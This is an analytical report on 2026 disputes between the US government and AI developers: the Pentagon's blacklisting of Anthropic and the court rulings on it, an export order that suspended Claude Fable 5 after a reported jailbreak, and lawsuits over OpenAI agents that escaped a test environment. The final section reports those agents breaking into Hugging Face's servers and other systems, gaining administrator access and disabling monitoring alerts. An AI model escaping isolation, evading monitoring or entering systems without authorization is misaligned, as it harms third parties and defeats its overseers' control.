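These arguments justify refusing to buy Claude. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. These arguments also give the Pentagon some reason to restrict its suppliers' use of Claude, since ending its own contract would not stop a supplier from building Claude into a system it sells to the military. But they give no reason to stop a defense contractor from using Claude in unrelated civilian work. The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no authority to forbid such use, according to Mondaq.

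### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which define the term differently. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

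| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
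| Early ruling | Judge blocked the designation, March 26 | Court refused to suspend the designation, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Judge struck down the designation, August 27 | Court upheld the designation 2–1, September 25 |

In California, Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 that covered both Trump's order and the designation. She delayed it for a week so that the government could appeal, and the Justice Department took the case to the Ninth Circuit the following Thursday (AP, 2026). The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another provider, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*.

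On August 27 Lin granted summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, on most of Anthropic's claims. She found that the designation did not fit Section 3252, because nothing suggested that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. The government's entire rationale came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. He warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. By August the government had backed away from the backdoor theory and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box"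 model, leaving only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

Lin also found three other legal faults:

- **Retaliation.** Anthropic's public defense of its restrictions was protected speech and a substantial motive for the sanctions. Michael's own memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.
- **Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government blacklisted it. Lin thought that the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how Claude works.
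- **Arbitrary decision-making.** Officials produced almost the entire record in two days, and they never explained how they got from a company's insistence on contract terms to a fear that it would poison its models. They also failed to show which milder measures they had considered.

Anthropic lost its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim measures, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

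The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8, it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. The judges nonetheless thought Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and expedited the case (CNA, *US court expedites Anthropic's legal battle with Department of Defense*). The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

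On September 25 Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the outcome depended on the word "manipulate". The majority held that Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that Section 4713 concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute, because "subvert" implies hostile intent and "manipulate" need not.

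Different statutory wording therefore explains much of the split, but not the disagreement about speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. It saw no causal link to the company's advocacy, since the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal even after Anthropic published its views on AI safety. Lin inferred from the same continued pursuit that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. Both inferences are reasonable, but years of tolerance do not rule out retaliation in the final week, because an official can be untroubled by a company's essays on AI policy and still want to punish it for embarrassing him during a negotiation.

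The courts also differed on procedure. The D.C. Circuit held that a chance to contest the exclusion afterward was enough, given the need to act quickly. It accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It also doubted that the label harmed Anthropic more than an ordinary contract termination for the same stated reasons would have, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion.

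Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. A general phrase at the end of a list normally takes its meaning from the items before it, so she read "otherwise manipulate" as limited to subversive or deceptive acts like sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor as a supply-chain risk for enforcing contract terms the government dislikes, even lawful terms applied in good faith. National Law Review gives an example unrelated to AI, in which a software company that can cut off access for nonpayment could "deny" the government its service and might therefore count as a supply-chain risk.

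Her reading seems to fit a law about sabotage and malicious code better, though the majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have repeated "an adversary" from the older statute. If the majority's reading stands, the government gains leverage over nearly every technology supplier, because most commercial software has features that could meet the definition.

Together the rulings removed the broadest sanctions but left the Pentagon's own ban in place. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. National Law Review points out that contractors do not know whether the ban covers an accounting tool that indirectly supports a military contract, so some may stop using Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

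On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full court. The company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to a summary of the petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 18, the administration opposed a rehearing by the full court, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

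### Whether the threat was leverage

Hegseth's ultimatum included a clear threat and demand, and a deadline. Whether it was leverage or an attempt to enforce the law depends partly on which statute he was threatening to use.

Section 3252 protects military systems from saboteurs. A saboteur would be just as dangerous after signing an "all lawful uses" clause, so Anthropic's signature could not have reduced the risk that the law addresses. The Pentagon must therefore have wanted the signature for another reason.

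Section 4713 is a harder case. If the D.C. Circuit is right that Anthropic's restrictions were themselves the supply-chain risk, then a threat aimed at removing them had the same purpose as the law and was ordinary enforcement, however harsh. But this reasoning does not fully match Hegseth's demand, because the majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, while Hegseth demanded a change in contract terms. Changing the contract would not have retrained the model, though it might have obliged Anthropic to supply one that complied.

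But Hegseth also threatened to cut Anthropic off from every other agency and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, and he and Trump then announced sanctions nearly that broad. Under either court's reading, this part of the threat was leverage. The government could not defend the ban on contractors' unrelated business even under Section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit did not uphold anything that broad under Section 4713.

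The Defense Production Act proposal supports the same conclusion. Lin observed that using that law would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which contradicts calling it a threat. The two proposals make more sense together as bargaining threats than as judgments about the company, since each was a way to get Claude without restrictions.

The Pentagon kept bargaining after it carried out its threat. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It would be strange to seek a contract with a suspected saboteur, so the email makes more sense if the designation was a way to get better terms. It also fits the D.C. Circuit's theory that the restrictions were the whole problem, because a deal that removed them would also have removed the risk.

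Officials also wanted another Anthropic model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. The company announced it in April and offered it to government agencies for cyber defense. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17, and news reports around that time said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. Lin cited these dealings as further evidence that the government did not fear sabotage. Michael answered in a May interview with CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its particular capabilities.

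The Mythos talks are weaker evidence of leverage than the March email. A government can consistently buy a cyber-defense tool from a company whose terms for weapons it rejects, but not from one it believes plans to sabotage its products. The talks do support the earlier prediction that a government will be harsh with a developer it can replace. Hegseth thought that other vendors could do Claude's work, so punishing Anthropic seemed to have little downside. Officials had fewer alternatives to Mythos, and they negotiated for it even while the Pentagon was defending the blacklist in court. However, the administration also restricted Mythos 5 for a few weeks in June through an export order.

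The Pentagon could not easily replace Claude immediately. Trump's order gave it six months to stop using Claude, and CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### Retaliation as a limit

Lin's ruling shows that the First Amendment can limit the government's leverage even when officials want a contract term and aren't trying to suppress speech. In *Vullo*, the New York insurance case, the alleged threat was meant to suppress the NRA's advocacy. Hegseth's demand for unrestricted use of Claude did not concern speech. Anthropic still won on this point in California because, in Lin's view, the government had punished the company for what it said while refusing.

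The protection therefore depends heavily on evidence of motive, and officials supplied a great deal of it. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", and Michael put his complaint about the press in an official memo. A more careful administration could have cited only the disputed contract term, which would have left Anthropic with a much weaker case. Even with the public insults, the D.C. Circuit accepted the contract dispute as the real reason for the blacklisting.

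The courts also gave Anthropic only partial relief. Lin blocked the wider sanctions within 17 days of the lawsuit, but her final judgment came six months after the ban, when the phase-out Trump had ordered was due to end. The D.C. Circuit had meanwhile left the other designation in force, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude while Anthropic was winning in California.

### What the pressure achieved

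The threat did not change Anthropic's position on its two restrictions. The company had dropped its other limits in ordinary negotiations before Hegseth set his deadline. Michael was still complaining about its terms of service in November, nearly nine months after the blacklisting.

The Pentagon had more success with the rest of the industry, though it is unclear how much the blacklisting contributed. On January 9, weeks before the ultimatum, Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. A rival that signed a new contract under that policy would have to accept the clause Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, which gave Hegseth at least one replacement.

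OpenAI's deal may have left some limits in place through a technical safeguard rather than the contract. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei described a "safety layer" to which OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed, and dismissed it as "safety theater". His judgment is weak evidence, because he was an angry competitor who had just lost the business. A developer can accept "all lawful uses" in a contract and still supply a model that refuses some requests. But under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, those refusals could themselves justify a supply-chain risk designation, so OpenAI would have little legal protection if the Pentagon later objected to them.

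Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Microsoft also backed Anthropic in the California case. The companies may have feared the precedent, but neither filing shows that any rival refused the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic claims that the blacklisting has cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. In March, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. No court has calculated these losses, and Anthropic has a reason to estimate them generously because it is suing over the blacklisting.

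Anthropic's total revenue kept growing fast under the sanctions. The company put its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $14 billion on February 12 and at more than $30 billion on April 6. The full ban was formally in force for most of the period after February 27. These figures don't show whether the sanctions slowed growth or whether the dispute attracted customers, because they cover the whole business and don't separate the effect of the blacklisting from demand for new models.

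Anthropic depended little on the Pentagon as a direct customer. A two-year agreement worth up to $200 million averages at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the company's February run rate. Losing that contract to keep the two restrictions meant giving up little revenue, which is one reason the ban on contractors' dealings was a much more serious threat. A smaller developer that earned most of its revenue from defense work would have struggled to survive even the narrow ban, and would have had a much stronger reason to sign.

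## The export order that shut down Claude Fable 5

The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department export order shut down Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, for all users in one evening.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such uses, while Mythos 5 had fewer because it was for members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

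Officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company left them running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

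### How an export rule reached people inside the United States

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country, but it did not literally order a shutdown. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the two legal devices involved. An "is informed" letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a license. A "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. Under the department's interpretation, letting a French engineer on a temporary visa use Fable 5 in San Francisco was an export to France.

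The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address shows roughly where a customer lives, but not the customer's nationality. Many people also reached the model through other companies' software, where Anthropic could not see who was using it. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so every foreign user Anthropic failed to identify was a legal risk. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute, complained in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* that it stopped Canadian and British employees from doing research.

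The legal basis was weak. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not say which military uses the models served. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, but someone who uses Fable 5 sends prompts and reads replies without ever seeing the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The bureau had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

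The department's best answer is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If access lets a foreign company copy the model's abilities, it looks more like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules do not treat sharing the program as a deemed export. The administration had also given up a clearer tool in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

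The order shut down Claude Fable 5 without a court settling these questions. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the department dropped the controls a week later. Anthropic complied and negotiated, as Lloyd's did in the New York insurance case.

### What the jailbreak showed

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them.

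Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. When it later tested other models on the same material, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. Anthropic had given her the report and had an interest in the outcome of its own tests. But outsiders had access to the models it compared, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim, and the government offered no comparable public evidence for its position.

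Officials thought Anthropic was too relaxed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to do either, according to Insider.gr's *Amazon*. An Anthropic source said the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

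The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order, since it concerned Fable 5's safeguards and the order also covered Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that suggests another reason. The administration had approved 111 organizations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked, according to a source close to the company, but the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Worries about foreign partners would explain an order based on nationality much better than a jailbreak that an American could use just as easily.

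### Amazon's warning

Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak on June 11, during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

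Reuters and The Information reported similar contacts, also from unnamed sources, and Axios reported that at least five other companies had called officials. Amazon would not discuss the conversations. In July a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, about Jassy's role. According to S&P Global (2026), he declined to confirm or deny it but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Both accounts could be true. Officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and a call could have prompted them to re-examine the safeguards, though they would have had to do so quickly because the order came one day after the call.

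Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, GeekWire reported, so it had little financial reason to get Anthropic's best product banned. The episode is still poor evidence that investors will restrain developers, because it is unclear whether Jassy expected a ban. He may have wanted Anthropic to fix a flaw that could hurt Amazon's cloud customers.

### How access returned

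Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26, Lutnick allowed approved organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he withdrew the license requirement for both models, which had been in force for 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

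Anthropic published what it had done and promised. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. For the future, the company promised to

- give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before release;
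- report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly;
- set up teams for joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing;
- work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of these promises sets a standard that a model must meet to stay on the market. The government's statements were vaguer. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. When he lifted the remaining controls, he wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

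The settlement did not address users' nationality. Foreigners regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, and Anthropic had still not announced a way to identify foreign users. The government had wanted the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and it used a rule about foreign access to get that. This was partly leverage, but it was milder than Pete Hegseth's ultimatum because a model that is harder to misuse is also less dangerous in foreign hands. The promised computing power has less to do with the original concern, but Anthropic described its promises as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals, and nothing public shows that officials demanded them.

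### Requests to OpenAI and control of the partner lists

OpenAI is not known to have received a comparable order. In late June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, and said that such reviews were not sustainable. Because "is informed" letters are confidential, OpenAI could have received one that never leaked, but officials' statements in June make this unlikely. One official told Axios that no other model had passed the threshold set by Mythos, and another told The Information that similar restrictions on other companies were unlikely.

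The administration may have treated OpenAI more gently because OpenAI could limit its release in advance and had just seen what might happen if it refused. Anthropic had already launched when officials objected. The difference in treatment might still look like favoritism, given the administration's feud with Anthropic over the Pentagon contract.

The request soon became a broader arrangement. On July 17, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organizations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the report, which relied on two people familiar with the matter. The companies now needed government approval for the partner lists of Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

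Officials had already cleared the list of 111 organizations before Fable 5 launched, but Anthropic had then been able to add 50 more and tell officials afterward.

The formal rules supported the White House's description. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework under which developers could share a model with the government up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose "trusted partners." But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path. A developer could lawfully refuse, but it would be refusing an agency that had just shut down a competitor's product. The Rhode Island book distributor in *Bantam Books* faced a similar choice. It is less certain that the First Amendment protects a developer here, because no court has decided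 whether access to a model counts as speech.

### A strong state or an arbitrary one

The Fable 5 order is the best evidence so far against the claim that governments will spare developers they depend on. Federal agencies wanted Mythos for cyber defense, and the administration regarded Anthropic's technology as part of the country's lead over China. The administration still withdrew the company's best models worldwide, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It acted over a danger to the state and the financial system, the kind of danger that a government has the most reason to act on when it depends on a developer.

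The government gave up only one developer's newest products for less than three weeks, since Anthropic's older models stayed online and rivals' models were unaffected. It restored Mythos 5 to major American firms and government agencies before the public got Fable 5 back. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic since February. An equally fast order against a developer it liked, over harm to consumers rather than national security, would be much stronger evidence that governments will restrain developers whose models benefit them.

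The other reading is that officials used an enormous power without telling anyone the rules. It is compatible with the first reading and has stronger evidence. Kessler confirmed that the order did not go through interagency review, though he said the law required none. A source told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not "screw with the White House."

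Fear of such an order is a poor substitute for deterrence, which works only if a firm can connect a penalty to a particular violation. Anthropic had announced its release in advance, tested its safeguards with the government and, by its own account, broken no stated rule. Other developers could learn from this to stay on good terms with officials, but not which safeguards were good enough. Staying on good terms may make models safer, or it may only make companies more obedient.

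Technology companies complained about the government's improvised approach. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, told Politico that the industry wanted a formal process instead of one-off licenses (PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026). Others were afraid to press for answers in case they became the next target. Executives at frontier companies told Politico that the approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed (Constantin, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, 2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the system "almost vibes-based" and said it had nearly stopped new releases. The second claim soon looked wrong, because Fable 5 returned within days.

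Companies prefer predictable rules, and some of these executives had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. But members of Congress from both parties had related concerns. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

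### Amodei's proposal for a power to block models

Two days before the order, Amodei published an essay asking for a legal power to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests. Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026) reported that he compared this power to the oversight of aircraft. After the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." In October it circulated a draft bill in Congress. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House.

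On November 30, Amodei set out five rules for legislation, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes:

1. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
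4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones.
5. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Companies that followed the rules would still be liable under ordinary injury law. This matters because established firms often want regulation partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

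Under a law like this, Anthropic would have known before June 9 which tests Fable 5 had to pass, and officials would have had to identify the test it failed. The law would also cover risks that export rules handle badly, such as a dangerous model that a developer uses only in its own offices with American staff. But notice and hearings take time, and if the Amazon jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, the delay might have left the model available for weeks. A workable law would therefore also need an emergency power, with a prompt review afterward.

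The main objection is that such rules favor incumbents. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was attacking its earlier support for regulation, more than a year before the November proposal, but the charge also applies to the new plan. Anthropic already assesses its internal models and works with embedded evaluators. A new competitor would have to set up both before earning any revenue, so the fixed cost would burden it more.

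Whether that happens depends mostly on where the law sets its thresholds. Anthropic describes its October bill as covering the most powerful models, whose makers already spend so much on computing that testing would add little to their costs. A small company below the threshold would be exempt. The waiting period could hurt the leading companies, because rivals could keep using weaker models for research while the leaders' best models sat idle. The clearest commercial benefit to Anthropic would come from proposals outside the five rules. Amodei also wants to stop shipments of AI chips to China and cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centers, which would directly weaken some of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic therefore has a commercial motive to support chip controls, but the security case for them does not depend on who profits.

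Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, said that slowing development was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

A statute would also leave regulators discretion over enforcement. The FAA, which Amodei cites as an example to follow, had clear authority over the 737 MAX and still let it fly after the first crash. An AI regulator that needed a developer's model could interpret a borderline test result in the developer's favor, though doing so quietly would be harder if the law required the results to be public.

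## The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The Commerce Department could shut down Fable 5 in one evening because it did not have to persuade a judge first. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs must persuade one, and they gained unusually strong facts for a case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and was running them in an environment it intended to be isolated. According to Mondaq, the agents reached the open internet on July 9 and two days later broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that California alleges about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion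 on July 16. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI has since disclosed a good deal, publishing a technical report and an independent report it had commissioned. On September 16 it issued a framework for disclosing such incidents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

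The parties disagree about what OpenAI knew before the attack. OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the intrusion. California alleges that for weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources. LASST, a nonprofit law group that has also sued, alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

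### Whether federal computer-fraud law applies

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, with human hackers in mind. Its main offenses depend on the defendant's state of mind. According to Mondaq, no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

| Provision of 18 U.S.C. § 1030 | What prosecutors must prove | Difficulty in a case against OpenAI |
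|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorization that obtains information | OpenAI gave no direct instruction to enter Hugging Face |
| (a)(4) | Access with intent to defraud | Somebody must have had a fraudulent purpose |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowing transmission of code that intentionally causes damage | Somebody must have wanted the damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorization that recklessly causes damage | Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access |

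The recklessness provision, (a)(5)(B), looks the most promising for a prosecutor, who could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it told highly capable models to exploit software flaws, deliberately weakened their safeguards and relied on imperfect isolation. That argument would establish that OpenAI caused the damage recklessly. The prosecutor would still have to show that the access was intentional, and the agents are not human employees, whose intentions the law automatically attributes to their employer.

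Prosecutors could rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers. The case shows that someone can commit this crime through software he no longer controls. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged how fast it would spread, whereas OpenAI gave its agents targets inside a test. A judge could see the attack on Hugging Face as OpenAI's instruction carried out in the wrong place, or as something nobody at the company intended.

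*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has the same limitation. A court allowed a claim that Porsche had intentionally accessed a car's system through a remote software update that caused unintended damage, but Porsche had chosen to send the update to its customers' cars.

The question of intent could therefore depend on what employees knew and did in the weeks before July 11. If they realized that agents were already inside other organizations' systems and let the tests continue, a prosecutor could argue that they had accepted the unauthorized access. If they overlooked the signs, their carelessness alone would not satisfy the intent requirement.

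The Justice Department has wide discretion over whether to bring such a case. The June 2 executive order that created the voluntary framework for sharing models also told the US attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. But nobody can force prosecutors to pursue a case, as the families of the Boeing victims discovered. If they declined to charge OpenAI, they could cite real doubt about intent, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were being legally cautious or were reluctant to damage a useful company.

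Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue without the department's permission, though the loss must usually be at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face probably spent more than that investigating the intrusion. It would have two years to file, but it would face the same argument about intent, and a claim based only on financial loss would recover only economic damages.

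Hugging Face also has commercial reasons to avoid suing OpenAI. It serves AI developers, and Nvidia, which is buying it, sells chips to OpenAI, an important customer. Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in any of the suits described below, which leaves public officials and outside groups to make the case about the attack on its servers.

### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Mint reported that this was the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

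The first claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight while breaking its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI allowed agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization.

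These two theories require different evidence. To prove deception, California must compare what OpenAI told people with what it was doing, but it need not settle whether an agent can intend anything. To prove that the testing itself was unlawful or unfair, it must show why OpenAI is responsible for what the agents did. Deception is probably easier to prove, but a company could comply with a ruling on deception by promising less.

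The second claim is public nuisance, which under California law means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Nuisance law began with problems like blocked roads and foul air, but California courts have applied it more broadly. In 2017, a state appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Bonta, the California Attorney General, argues that unsafe testing's potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

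OpenAI can reply that lead paint stayed on the walls, whereas the July attack on Hugging Face ended within days. California therefore needs to show a continuing danger. It cites unauthorized access to software repositories, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. It also says that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI and others identified these incidents after the Hugging Face attack, but some may have happened before it. IBTimes UK reports that the agents accessed nonpublic data from Australian government websites in June. An intrusion after the July attack would be better evidence that OpenAI's new safeguards do not work.

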